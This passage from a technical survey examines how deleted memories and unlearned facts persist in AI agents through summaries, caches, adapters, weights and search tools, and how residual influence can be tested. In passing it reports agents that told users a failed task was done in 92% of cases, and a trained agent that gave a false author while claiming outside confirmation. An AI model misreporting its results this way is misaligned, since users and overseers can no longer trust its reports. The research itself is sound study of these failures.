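Cutting only the target's own tokens out of the key-value cache didn't work either. Depending on the benchmark, 13% to 93% of sessions still leaked, because the model had computed later cache entries using the target. The agent's tool use also differed more from the control's, with the difference score rising from 0.38 with no deletion to 0.47. Removing the target and everything derived from it stopped the leaks but left a score of about 0.23, because the agent now lacked summaries and plans that the control had.

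Replay brought both leaks and the action score to zero, as the replay theorem predicts. When the researchers gave replay and the full reset the same random numbers, all 450 sampled responses were identical, token for token. With different random numbers, four measures of behaviour showed no detectable difference between the two, though Yao and colleagues point out that this alone would not prove them equivalent. Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for the full reset.

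### Acting on a memory without mentioning it

The last column of the table comes from a test that doesn't depend on what the agent says. In 30 scenarios, the agent had to choose between two nearly equivalent providers. The user had earlier excluded one of them and then revoked that preference. The agent faced each choice twice, with the order of the providers reversed.

No agent ever stated the revoked preference, so a test that searches replies for it would have passed every method. But agents whose record had been deleted avoided the excluded provider in 100% of choices, compared with 32% for the control, a residual influence of 68 percentage points. The control picked the excluded provider 68% of the time for reasons unrelated to the preference, so assuming that an unbiased agent would pick each provider half the time would have underestimated the influence at 50 points.

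Removing forbidden wording from the session and rebuilding it from the cleaned text also left avoidance at 100%, because the model had paraphrased the preference. When the researchers added the excluded brand's name to the forbidden list, avoidance fell to 35% if the software cleaned every summary and note, but stayed at 80% if it cleaned only the source. Even cleaning every summary and note could miss the Norvik purchasing plan, which may not contain the brand's name.

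These agents were also still in their original session, so 100% avoidance after a record deletion is unsurprising. The experiment provides strong evidence that a search for leaked text can miss a large effect on behaviour, but little evidence about how often such an effect outlasts the session.

A memory can also influence answers on unrelated subjects. According to *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a single stored line about the user's preferences cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 482 words to 38. In another test, the memory recorded that the user gets anxious easily. In 61% to 78% of cases, DeepSeek's written reasoning then included a decision to leave out specific information because of the user, compared with 1% for a neutral memory. Two other models did so in only about 1% of cases. These memories were intact, so the study doesn't measure what remains after deletion, but it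 suggests that a tester who asks only about the subject of a deleted memory could miss much of its influence.

### How past experience shapes later tasks

Agents store their own work as well as facts about users. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies three agents that store their work. One answers questions about medical records, one plans the path of a car, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. For every new task, the software retrieves the most similar past tasks and shows the model how it handled them.

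The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. This effect, called experience-following, helps when the old output was right but spreads mistakes when it was wrong. With a fixed memory of 100 examples, the medical agent got 16.9% of its tasks right. Storing every new solution lowered this to 13.0%, while storing only solutions that matched the known correct answer raised it to 38.9%.

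A deleted memory can also keep influencing an agent through experience-following. If the agent copies a faulty solution from one record and the software saves the result, the new record contains the same fault. Deleting the first record leaves the second in place, and the agent may copy that one next.

Xiong and colleagues also tested deletion. One rule removed records that had tended to lead to poor results. When results were scored against the known correct answers, this rule raised the medical agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model scored the results instead, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model's scores sometimes led to the removal of useful examples. Another rule removed records that the agent seldom retrieved. It shrank the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302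 and left accuracy practically unchanged, at 39.0%.

Deleting experience can thus help, harm or make no difference on average. These figures don't show whether a particular record still influences the agent, so Xu and colleagues' survey of unlearning classes the study as having no test of target removal. An average can also stay the same while many individual results change. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore counts separately how often memory turns a failure into a success and how often it does the reverse. Because chance alone changes some outcomes, it compares these counts with those from rerunning the agent without memory. Existing memory methods turned successes into failures about as often as the rerun did, or more often.

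*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes a control with no experience. In its experiments, agents learned to use a calendar or task list, and then the service changed without announcement, for instance by reversing which end of a priority scale was highest. When the documentation didn't explain what the values meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in all of them, and agents with out-of-date experience in only 23%. When agents with out-of-date experience failed, they told the user in 92% of cases that the task was done.

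The same study compares a continuing conversation with stored notes, which the experiments on running sessions did not do. Compared with valid experience, out-of-date experience lowered the success rate by 53 percentage points when the old task was still in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent had only a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. These tests did not involve deletion, and the effect on a supplier choice may be quite different. Still, the results suggest that a surviving note can have a considerable influence in a new session, though less than the conversation itself.

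A test of residual influence should let the agent write its own summaries and plans, because a history written by researchers can understate the effect. When the researchers wrote the earlier task's history themselves and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied the checking too, and the loss fell from 54 points to 11.

### A test for the Norvik assistant

The Norvik assistant can be tested with two agents and a set of supplier choices:

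1. Run the ten days twice. One agent receives the day-3 remark about Norvik. The control receives a neutral message of similar length, perhaps about the office printer. All other user messages are the same.
2. On day 10, delete the remark from the first agent and the neutral message from the control, using the same procedure. The request should not name Norvik, since the agent might store the request.
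3. Save both agents, and start every question from a new copy of the saved state. Otherwise an answer to one question could enter memory and affect the next.
4. Ask both agents to choose between Norvik and another supplier for the same order, with similar prices and delivery times. Ask again with the two suppliers listed in the opposite order.
5. Record how often each agent avoids Norvik, and keep the full replies.

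Reversing the order matters even though both agents see the same lists, because if the model nearly always picks the first supplier, a list with Norvik second leaves almost no room for the remark to increase avoidance. The tester should run the choices once in a new session and once in the session that was open on day 10, and report the results separately. A third agent that keeps the remark would show whether the choices are sensitive enough to detect its influence. If that agent hardly avoids Norvik either, a small difference between the other two is little evidence that the deletion worked.

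Suppose the control avoids Norvik in 32% of choices, the baseline that Yao and colleagues measured for their providers. The number of choices required depends on how small an effect the tester wants to detect. Each matched choice gives a difference of 1 if only the exposed agent avoids Norvik, −1 if only the control does, and 0 if they agree. If $d$ is the share of choices on which the agents disagree, these differences have variance $d - \Delta^2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

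$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{d - \Delta^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 7.85\,\frac{d - \Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

matched choices. If the two agents' choices are statistically independent, their avoidance rates $p_E$ and $p_N$ determine $d$:

$$d = p_E(1 - p_N) + p_N(1 - p_E)$$

For an effect of five percentage points, $p_E = 0.37$ and $p_N = 0.32$, so $d \approx 0.453$ and $n \approx 7.85 \times 0.4507/0.0025$, or about 1,400. Other effects work out as follows:

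| Avoidance by the exposed agent | Residual influence | Matched choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 20 points | about 90 |
| 42% | 10 points | about 360 |
| 37% | 5 points | about 1,400 |
| 34% | 2 points | about 8,700 |

Ten choices per agent would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the 68 points in the provider experiment. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of choices needed. Matching the two agents closely reduces noise because they then agree on most choices. If they disagree on only 15% of choices, about 460 choices are enough to detect a five-point effect.

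These numbers assume that one choice tells the tester nothing about the next, which is false for choices that all depend on the same day-5 summary. A thousand questions to one pair of agents would measure the consequences of a single summary very precisely. To learn about the assistant in general, the tester has to repeat the ten days. With $m$ choices per repetition and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the required number grows by the factor

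$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 choices per repetition and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. Detecting a five-point effect then requires about 4,100 matched choices, or about 205 repetitions of the ten days for each agent.

A small test will often find no significant difference even when one exists, so showing that a deletion worked requires a different analysis. On 96 long conversations, Ramesh found 15 disclosures after the edit and 13 in the control, with a 95% interval for the difference from 0 to 5.2 percentage points. That range is consistent with no difference or with one of about five points. Because Ramesh had not decided beforehand what difference would be small enough to ignore, the study could not establish that the two conditions were equivalent.

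For Norvik, the tester might decide in advance to ignore any effect under five points and then require the whole 90% interval to lie between −5 and +5. If there is no effect and the choices are independent, about 1,500 choices give an 80% chance of meeting this standard. The result would cover only choices like the ones in the test, so the assistant might still add an unexplained warning when someone asks it to draft a contract with Norvik.

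If the agents differ, the tester can look for the cause by removing the purchasing plan from a copy of the exposed agent and giving that copy the same choices again. If the difference disappears, the plan was preserving the remark's influence. If it doesn't, the tester can remove the summary next.

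## Which knowledge sits in the weights and which in external memory

What deleting a fact from external memory achieves depends on where else the agent can get the fact. The agent may keep repeating it because the model learned it in training, and then no change to the store will help. Removing stored items one at a time can therefore find the cause of a leak only if the cause is in external memory.

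### Four cases

The dispute with Norvik is the simplest case. If the model's training text never mentioned it, the fact is stored only in external memory. Once the software has deleted the day-3 record and everything derived from it, the agent has no remaining source for the fact.

Other facts are only in the weights. Suppose the assistant adds 19% value-added tax to orders from Germany. Nobody told it the rate, but many web pages in the model's training data include it. If the user asks the assistant to forget the rate, there is no memory entry to delete. The software could add an instruction not to use the rate, but that would only suppress the knowledge, which would remain in the weights.

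Some facts are in both the weights and external memory. The firm's phone number has been on its website for years, and the user also gave it to the agent on day 2. Deleting the day-2 record removes the copy the agent would reliably find. The model may still produce the number from its weights, though models often fail to recall details that were rare in their training data.

Finally, a fact may be in neither the weights nor external memory but still be easy to infer from what remains. Suppose a user deletes their date of birth, but another record mentions their fortieth birthday party on 12 May 2026. *Deletion Isn't Enough* (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026) points out that duties of confidentiality often cover a statement that must not be revealed, whereas retrieval systems remove documents or restrict access to them. A control that was never exposed to the date of birth but has the party record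 would work out the date too, so the deletion passes a test of residual influence but fails a user who wanted the date kept private.

A tester can tell most of these cases apart by asking the same question under three conditions. In an ideal test, the answers would be as follows:

| Where the fact is | Memory intact | Entry deleted | Entry deleted, retrieval off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in memory | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
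| Only in the weights | Right | Right (nothing to delete) | Right |
| In both | Right | Right | Right |
| Inferable from other entries | Right | Right | Wrong |

The second and third rows give the same answers, but a look at the store shows whether there was an entry.

### Models trained to look facts up

Nobody has a list of the facts in an ordinary model's weights, so a user can't know beforehand which case applies. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this during training by teaching a model to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. The published version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026), calls the result a limited memory language model.

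GPT-4o first marked the facts in 1,000 documents as triples of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. A smaller model learned from these examples and marked the facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million triples and a new training text, in which a database lookup and the value it returns come just before the original wording of each fact.

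The model then trains on this text with one change to the usual loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The factor $m_t$ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. In ordinary training, $m_t$ is 1 for every token.

With the factor at zero, training rewards the model for requesting Napoleon's birth date at the right moment, but not for producing the returned date from his name alone. The original words "August 15, 1769" still count towards the loss, but the model can copy them from the returned value just before them, so storing the date in its weights would do little to reduce the loss. This applies only to facts that the annotating model marked. The model learns the unmarked facts as it would in ordinary training.

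When someone uses the model, it writes a lookup, and the software returns the value of the triple with the closest embedding. If no triple is similar enough, it returns "unknown".

This approach requires annotating the whole training text in advance, and every lookup adds tokens during training and use. Triples also suit only some kinds of knowledge, such as a company's founding date, and not instructions such as "avoid Norvik". However, the largest model, with 382 million weights, answered 50.8% of questions about rare facts, compared with 22.7% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same corpus. The two scored practically the same on tests of general language understanding.

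*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relaxed some of these limits. Its model searches with one of its hidden representations instead of a written query, and an entry can hold any short passage of text. Each lookup adds one step plus the length of the passage. The largest database has about 2.2 billion entries, but the models are still small, with at most 360 million weights.

Both groups tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, by removing the forget set's entries from the database. Afterward, the model did not differ significantly in a statistical test from one trained without those facts. Its other abilities did not suffer, whereas unlearning with NPO reduced them. The result is promising but does not prove that the models are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues also warn that scores based on answer probabilities are not directly comparable between their model and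 ordinary ones, because the reference answers contain lookups.

For an agent, such a model would mainly help with facts that would otherwise be in both the weights and external memory, such as the firm's phone number. It would make no difference to the Norvik remark, which was never in the weights.

### An audit of 12,228 deletions

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined individual facts under the three conditions in the table above. They tested the released model, which has 382 million weights, on 2,038 facts, each phrased in six ways, for a total of 12,228 deletions. For each deletion, they removed the fact's triple and any triple that stated the same fact under other names.

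Only 100 of the facts came from the released database. The others came from twelve small databases about countries, politicians and sports, which Raeesi and Roed had built to make deletion harder in different ways:

| Database | Right before deletion | Right after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|
| Released database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
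| Similar entries with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Other entries with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 14 times. Nearly all the answers that survived deletion therefore depended on entries still in the database. In one example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the triple naming Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The lookup then returned an entry naming it as the seat of the country's government, and the model answered correctly. This is an example of the fourth case, in which a deleted fact can be inferred from what remains.

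Such answers were probably more common because the audit's software was set to return the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the lookup. Returning "unknown" instead would have prevented some of them, but not those drawn from entries that closely match the lookup.

Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting every entry whose embedding is close enough to that of the deleted entry. This would delete the entry about the seat of government, but it might also delete the one that lists New York as the country's largest city, which is about the same subject but is unrelated to the capital.

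The averages understate the problem in the worst databases. In three of the twelve small databases, which hold 480 of the 2,038 facts, the model scored 1% or less before any deletion. Deletion could hardly lower these scores, so these facts can't be used to judge how well it works. One of the three databases belongs to the group with the highest survival rate, 13.6%. In the countries database of the same group, the model still gave the deleted answer about 35% of the time. On direct questions, its score for matching the words of the correct answer fell only from 0.63 to 0.47.

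### Whether the weights are empty

The figure of 0.11% suggests that these facts are only in the database. The model's low accuracy before deletion does little to weaken this conclusion, because the figure is still only about 0.3% among the facts that the model got right with the database intact.

The way the audit switched retrieval off is a more serious concern. Its software apparently answered the model's lookups with "unknown", and another setting made the model more likely to perform a lookup. A model that has learned to copy the returned value may well answer "unknown" even if its weights could supply the fact.

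Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues instead tested models that had to answer without the database. The results look quite different:

| Model size and test | Ordinary model | Limited memory model | Same model without the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million weights, biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| 382 million weights, completing statements | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| 360 million weights, rare facts | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
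| 360 million weights, completing statements | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |

Without the database, the models were almost as accurate as ordinary models at writing biographies and answering questions about rare facts, though both did badly. When completing statements, they got 59% to 74% as many right as the ordinary models did. Some of these answers must be guesses. One test item describes a man as "an Indian" followed by a blank, and "actor" is a reasonable guess even without knowing who he is. Neither comparison includes a model that had never seen the facts, so neither shows how much guessing contributes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

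Even a score of zero wouldn't settle the question, because unlearned models that scored zero have regained their answers after brief fine-tuning.

A relearning test would be more informative, but none of these studies of limited memory models fine-tuned a model after deleting facts to see whether they returned. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) has a suitable protocol, which fine-tunes models on paragraphs about 18 erased concepts and leaves out direct answers to the test questions. For a limited memory model, the tester would delete the facts from the database, block all lookups, and fine-tune on related text that also omits the answers. The control would be a model trained on the same corpus without those facts. Facts that the annotation caught would presumably stay forgotten, because training gave the model little reason to store them, but facts that the annotation missed might return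 easily.

### Knowledge with an address inside the weights

The closest existing test involves a different kind of model, which keeps knowledge in its weights but sorts it by source during training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) divides the neurons in part of each layer into a shared group, which is active for every text, and a large pool. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates its own small random selection from the pool. Training doesn't assign details to particular neurons, but details from one source tend to settle in that source's neurons because few other texts alter them, while the shared group learns what many sources have in common. To make the model forget an article, the software stops activating that article's neurons.

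Ghosal and colleagues trained such a model with a billion weights on web text and the Harry Potter books, then switched off the neurons assigned to the books. They fine-tuned it on part of the books and measured how well it predicted the rest. The model relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning reversed the effect of NPO, an ordinary unlearning method, within ten steps. This suggests that separating knowledge during training can prevent the fast relearning seen after ordinary unlearning.

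The Wikipedia experiment by Ghosal and colleagues also shows the fourth case in trained models. Some facts appeared in only one article, but a model retrained without that article still preferred the correct answer, and so did the model with the article's neurons switched off. They call these inferred facts.

Switching neurons off leaves their weights in place, though, so anyone who has the model and knows the article's title can switch them on again. By the definitions used for unlearning, this is suppression. Setting the weights to zero would remove the information for good, but other articles use the same neurons. In the Wikipedia model, each of about six million articles uses 100 of the 8,000 pool neurons in a layer, so each neuron serves about

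$$6{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{100}{8{,}000} = 75{,}000$$

articles. One permanent deletion zeroes 1.25% of the pool. After $k$ deletions, a share of about $0.9875^k$ is left, which is only half after 55 deletions. Permanent removal on this design would therefore suit rare requests much better than a service whose users delete things every day.

Learned memory layers have even less structure. These are large tables of keys and values inside a model. Training fills them in, and the model uses a few entries for each token. The tables look like a database, but Feldman and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect or edit them directly. Training may spread one fact over many entries and use one entry for many facts, so deleting a fact resembles machine unlearning. Deletion may also do damage. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which introduced the design that Ghosal and colleagues build on, reports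 that memorised text in an ordinary model often relies on general abilities, so removing it afterwards tends to harm them.

Even if a model has separate neurons for each source, its developers can delete only the sources they defined before training. If they treated a whole conversation as one source, they couldn't remove the sentence about Norvik without losing the rest.

### Conversations used for later training

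Some providers train later models on users' conversations under certain settings, so the Norvik remark can enter the weights even after the user has deleted it. Suppose the provider collects training data on day 9, the user deletes the remark on day 10, and the provider releases a new model a month later. The deletion clears the assistant's memory but not the training data. If the new model memorises the remark, the fact will have moved from memory to the weights.

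The provider could make memorisation less likely beforehand. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) masks personal details in the text before fine-tuning and measures how many email addresses an attacker can still extract. Masking gave a better balance between privacy and performance than removing duplicate texts, but took longer to prepare. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, study leaving personal information out of the training loss, much as limited memory models do with facts.

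These methods reduce the risk only for text that someone has recognised as sensitive. A filter that looks for names and addresses might miss "avoid Norvik because of a legal dispute", which contains no personal details. Deleting the conversation before training is simpler and more reliable.

### Memories consolidated into adapters

An agent might also train on its own records so that it no longer has to retrieve them. It would usually do this by training an adapter, a small add-on to the weights like the correction $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained to make a model forget. Their adapter hides knowledge that is still in the original weights, whereas an adapter trained on an agent's records contains knowledge that the original weights never had.

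If the agent keeps a separate adapter for each record or small group of records, deleting an adapter is like erasing a record, because the software deletes the adapter's file and leaves the others unchanged. Deleting an adapter trained on all of day 3 would also remove the rest of that day's memories, but the software could train a new one from the remaining records. Separate adapters become inconvenient as they multiply. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) describes systems in which a router chooses among adapters for every input. Their memory use grows with the number of adapters, and the router slows each answer.

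A single adapter for all memories avoids this, but then deletion resembles unlearning a model. *MAAT* (2026) starts with an adapter trained on a set of facts over frozen weights. It applies gradient ascent to the forget set, removes parts of the adapter associated with the unwanted facts and then repairs the rest. *U-CAN* (2026) does something similar for a recommendation system trained on users' data. Both change only the adapter, which protects the original model but doesn't show that the facts have left the adapter. *MAAT* mainly measures whether a second language model finds the correct answer in the output, which on its own can't distinguish removal from suppression.

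Exact deletion is more practical for an adapter than for a whole model. If the software has kept the original records, it can discard the adapter and train a new one without the deleted record. An adapter for one user's memories would need far less training than the model, but retraining it for every deletion request could still be too expensive for a provider with millions of users.

The software may also merge adapters into the model's weights:

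$$W = W_0 + \sum_k \Delta W_k$$

$W_0$ is the original weight matrix and $\Delta W_k$ is the change from adapter $k$. If every adapter was trained separately on $W_0$ and the software saved $\Delta W_3$, subtracting it leaves the same weights as if day 3's adapter had never existed, apart from rounding errors. The same subtraction makes deletion from a flat store exact.

Deleting a day's data by subtracting its adapter fails if the agent merges each day's adapter before training the next one. The adapter from day 5 then depends on weights that already contain day 3, and so do all later adapters. Subtracting $\Delta W_3$ doesn't remove its influence on those adapters, so exact deletion requires replay from the weights before day 3. If the software has saved neither those weights nor the records, only approximate unlearning is possible.

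### Stored vectors and caches that nobody can read

Some external memories are lists of numbers with no readable text. An agent might save the key-value cache of a long conversation to avoid processing it again, or condense a week of messages into a few vectors that the model takes directly as input. Such a memory is outside the weights and has an address, so the software can erase it like any other file.

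The difficulty is knowing what to erase, because nobody can search a file of numbers for "Norvik". The software has to rely entirely on records of what each vector was computed from. If a vector came from the day-3 record alone, erasing it works as well as erasing text. If it condenses the whole week, the software has to erase the entire vector and compute a new one from the remaining messages. In a saved cache, the entries after the remark depend on it, so the software has to discard everything from the remark onward and process the later text again.

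Even a database with readable entries can have this problem. In Feldman and colleagues' system, each entry pairs a readable passage with an unreadable vector that the software uses to find the passage. The model computes that vector while processing the source document, so the vector can depend on everything earlier in the document. Suppose an article gives a person's date of birth in its first sentence and their employer in its third. Deleting the entry for the date removes the passage and its vector, but the vector for the employer may still contain information about the date.

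The model never receives these vectors as text, so the traces would matter mainly to someone with access to the database files. Whether they could recover the date is unknown, though the attacks on ordinary embeddings suggest it may sometimes be possible. A cautious operator could remove the date from the source document and recompute the vectors for everything after it. This takes more work than deleting one entry but far less than retraining a model.

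## How an agent regains deleted information from its weights and tools

Suppose the Norvik assistant mentions the legal dispute on day 11, a day after the user asked it to delete that memory. It may have read the day-5 summary, which the deletion missed, or it may have found a newspaper article about the dispute, in which case the deletion could have been perfect. The user can't tell which happened from the assistant's message alone.

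### Leftovers and new sources

Relearning happens when fine-tuning brings back knowledge that unlearning failed to remove from the weights. In reacquisition, the agent gets the deleted information again from a source that the deletion didn't cover. A summary that survives deletion is closer to relearning because it remains in the memory that the user wanted cleaned, although the agent can use it without training.

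Whether a fact has been reacquired or was left over depends on what the deletion was supposed to cover. A fact that the model produces from its weights is reacquired if the request covered only external memory, but left over if the request covered the whole agent. Lin and colleagues therefore define unlearning for agents relative to a declared boundary, which specifies the sources that the deletion covers.

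| Source of the dispute on day 11 | Did the deletion fail? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The day-5 summary | Yes | Delete or rebuild the summary |
| The weights, after training on the firm's conversations | Only if the request covered the weights | Retrain or unlearn |
| A newspaper article | No | Restrict searches, if anything |
| The user, who mentions it again | No | None, though the agent could ask before saving it |

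A tester can tell these cases apart by blocking one source at a time, or by giving the same tools to a control agent that never saw the day-3 remark. If the control finds the newspaper article as often as the tested agent does, the remark made no difference.

The simplest way for a coding agent to regain deleted information is to read the same file again. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of two agents' working history while the agents worked on 100 software problems. They did this to save computation, so the files stayed on disk, and a short note marked each deletion. The agents often reread the files. When the researchers deleted tool outputs after a delay of two turns, the share of file reads that repeated an earlier one rose to as much as 7.5 times its normal level. With immediate deletion it rose to as much as 10.6 times,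 though in those runs the agent never saw the output before it was deleted. This rereading doesn't make the deletion a failure, because the agents were allowed to read the files and needed them for the task.

### The loop between weights and memory

Reacquired information is harder to remove once the agent saves it. Suppose the firm's phone number is in both the model's weights and a record from day 2, and the software erases that record on day 10. On day 12 the user asks for a letter to a customer, the model fills in the number from its weights, and the agent saves the letter. The number is now back in external memory, with no link to the old record, and the agent can read it from the letter even when the model would not have recalled it.

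*Agentic Unlearning* calls this loop backflow and also describes the reverse, from memory to weights. Suppose the provider has made the model unlearn the Norvik dispute, but the day-5 summary survives. The agent retrieves the summary on day 11 and mentions the dispute in a new plan. If the provider later trains on that conversation, the dispute enters the weights again. The paper also describes retrieval as a kind of relearning, although retrieval doesn't change the weights and its effect ends when the text leaves the context window.

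The first loop can start only if training put the fact into the weights, so it doesn't threaten the Norvik remark unless the provider trains on the firm's conversations. The reverse loop is the greater danger for private remarks like this one.

A prompt can sometimes revive a fact that it doesn't contain. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on unlearned models in which only the prompt could be changed. Emphasising the keywords that a model had relied on to answer correctly recovered about twice as much supposedly unlearned knowledge as sampling the unlearned model's answers at random. The knowledge must have come from the weights. In an agent, a leftover note with the right keywords might have the same effect, even if it doesn't state the fact.

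### Synchronized Backflow Unlearning

*Agentic Unlearning* proposes to break the loop by cleaning both parts for every deletion request. Its method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, works as follows:

1. Add the identifiers of the deleted memories to a permanent blocklist. Every memory search checks its results against this list.
2. Follow the provenance links from those memories to everything derived from them. Remove derived items that have no other source, and mark the agent's stored reflections as outdated.
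3. Erase the memories and their embeddings, and rebuild the search index once the blocklist has more than 100 entries.
4. Train the model to be uncertain about the deleted information while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.

The loss for the last step is

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda_F T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}\right)$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities on the forget set, $p_\theta$, are from those of a network with random weights, $p_{\theta_0}$. The temperature $T$ controls how flat both distributions are, and $\lambda_F$ sets the balance. A random network spreads its probability over many words, so imitating it should make the model unsure instead of confidently wrong.

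The method cleans the memory first because training the weights while old memories can still reach the prompt might teach the model the deleted facts again. This is a good reason if the training prompts include retrieved memories, but the loss as written doesn't include any, and the experiments don't compare the two orders. Cleaning the memory first also means that until step 4 is finished, the model can still produce the fact from its weights, and a running agent could save it to memory again. The blocklist wouldn't catch the new entry because it contains only the identifiers of old ones. Pausing the agent until the memory and the weights are both clean would avoid this.

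Step 2 also has a weakness. The paper's formal definition requires removing everything derived from a deleted memory, but the procedure keeps derived items that have another source. The day-5 summary could be one of them.

The main experiment used a medical model with eight billion weights and a memory of 2,000 entries. The method had to remove 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions:

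| Version | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Membership attack (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.33% | 91.00% | 0.637 |
| Weights cleaned | 74.33% | 91.00% | 0.583 |
| Memory cleaned | 85.67% | 88.33% | 0.621 |
| Both cleaned | 73.00% | 92.50% | 0.552 |

The membership attack uses the model's loss on a question to guess whether the question was in its training data. Cleaning both the weights and the memory brings the attack closest to chance, but almost all of the fall in accuracy comes from cleaning the weights. Adding the memory steps lowers accuracy by another 1.33 points, which is roughly how much the results vary between runs.

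A bigger problem is that the targets are public exam questions rather than patients' records, and a good medical model can answer most of them without having seen them. The original model did no better on the 100 questions it was supposed to forget than on unseen ones. A control model that had never seen the 100 questions would presumably get about 90% right, so 73% is well below the score to aim for. As with BLADE, the method seems to have suppressed the answers, and here it has made the model worse at medicine it should still know. Invented patient records would be a better test because no model could guess their contents.

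The paper's main text reports no relearning test. The loss acts only on output probabilities, as in methods that have failed such tests, so there is little reason to assume that the knowledge has left the weights. In a separate test of the memory, the rate at which searches returned a deleted entry fell from 100% to zero. The evidence that backflow occurs is a single diagnostic case study, so although the loop is plausible, its frequency is unknown.

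### Recovering unlearned facts with search tools

Web search gives an agent a source that no deletion inside the agent can reach. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, consider a provider that unlearns facts from a model and releases it, after which someone else builds an agent around it. The facts concerned 100 famous people and, in a second benchmark, the Harry Potter books. The agents could search the web, Wikipedia and local databases. The score for a reply is the percentage of the correct answer's words that it contains in the right order. These are the results on the famous people for Qwen-3-4B, a model with four billion weights:

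| Version | Model alone | Agent without tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 62.2 | 74.6 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 45.8 | 68.6 |
| After NPO and training against recovery | Not reported | 45.1 | 47.5 |

The middle column separates the effect of the tools from that of the agent software around the model. After unlearning with NPO, the software added 1.2 points and the tools another 22.8. The original model also gained 12.4 points from the tools, so part of the rise is what a search engine would add to any model. With a model of eight billion weights, unlearning made almost no difference once tools were available. The unlearned agent scored 86.0 and the original agent 86.7, although the models scored 28.3 and 58.2 on their own.

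Reacquiring the information through tools would produce this pattern. A model that had never read about Stephen King could also look up where he was born, but the study didn't test one. The high scores with tools are therefore weak evidence of how well NPO removed the information from the weights.

In one published example, the agent got the answer from its weights instead of its search results. When asked where King was born, the unlearned model on its own replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. As an agent, it searched for King's stories, found nothing about his birthplace, and then correctly answered Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". Filtering the search results would not have prevented this. Counting how often the correct answer appeared in the search results would show how common such cases are.

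To prevent recovery, Chen and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated behaviour more likely. A second language model rated each attempt at a forgotten question. It gave 1 point for a refusal or an uninformative reply, deducted half a point for a search for the forgotten fact even if the search exposed nothing, and deducted 2 points for revealing the answer. This training lowered the score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. Instructing the agent to search before answering raised it to 59.6.

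This is suppression by design, since the model learns to withhold an answer even when a tool has just supplied it. It may also give a false answer, which is worse for the user than a refusal. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the trained agent named Ramsey Campbell instead of H. P. Lovecraft and added that external knowledge confirmed its answer.

### What AUBench's memory contained

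Lin and colleagues built AUBench to test weights, memory and tools together. It uses the 200 fictitious authors from TOFU, so the live web can't supply the answers. Two models with eight billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, unlearned ten of the authors by one of three methods. They then answered questions alone, with memories from the program Mem0, with a search tool for local pages, or with both. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. Averaged over the six unlearned models, the results were:

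| Available sources | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 29.7% | 34.9% |
| Weights and memory | 33.7% | 56.8% |
| Weights and search | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| All three | 20.6% | 39.8% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore unlearned answers. This counts as reacquisition only if the memory contained the answers, and the paper contradicts itself on whether it did. Its text describes records for all 200 authors and states that memory restores access to the target knowledge. But according to the caption of its main diagram, neither the memory nor the search pages contain any record of the forgotten authors.

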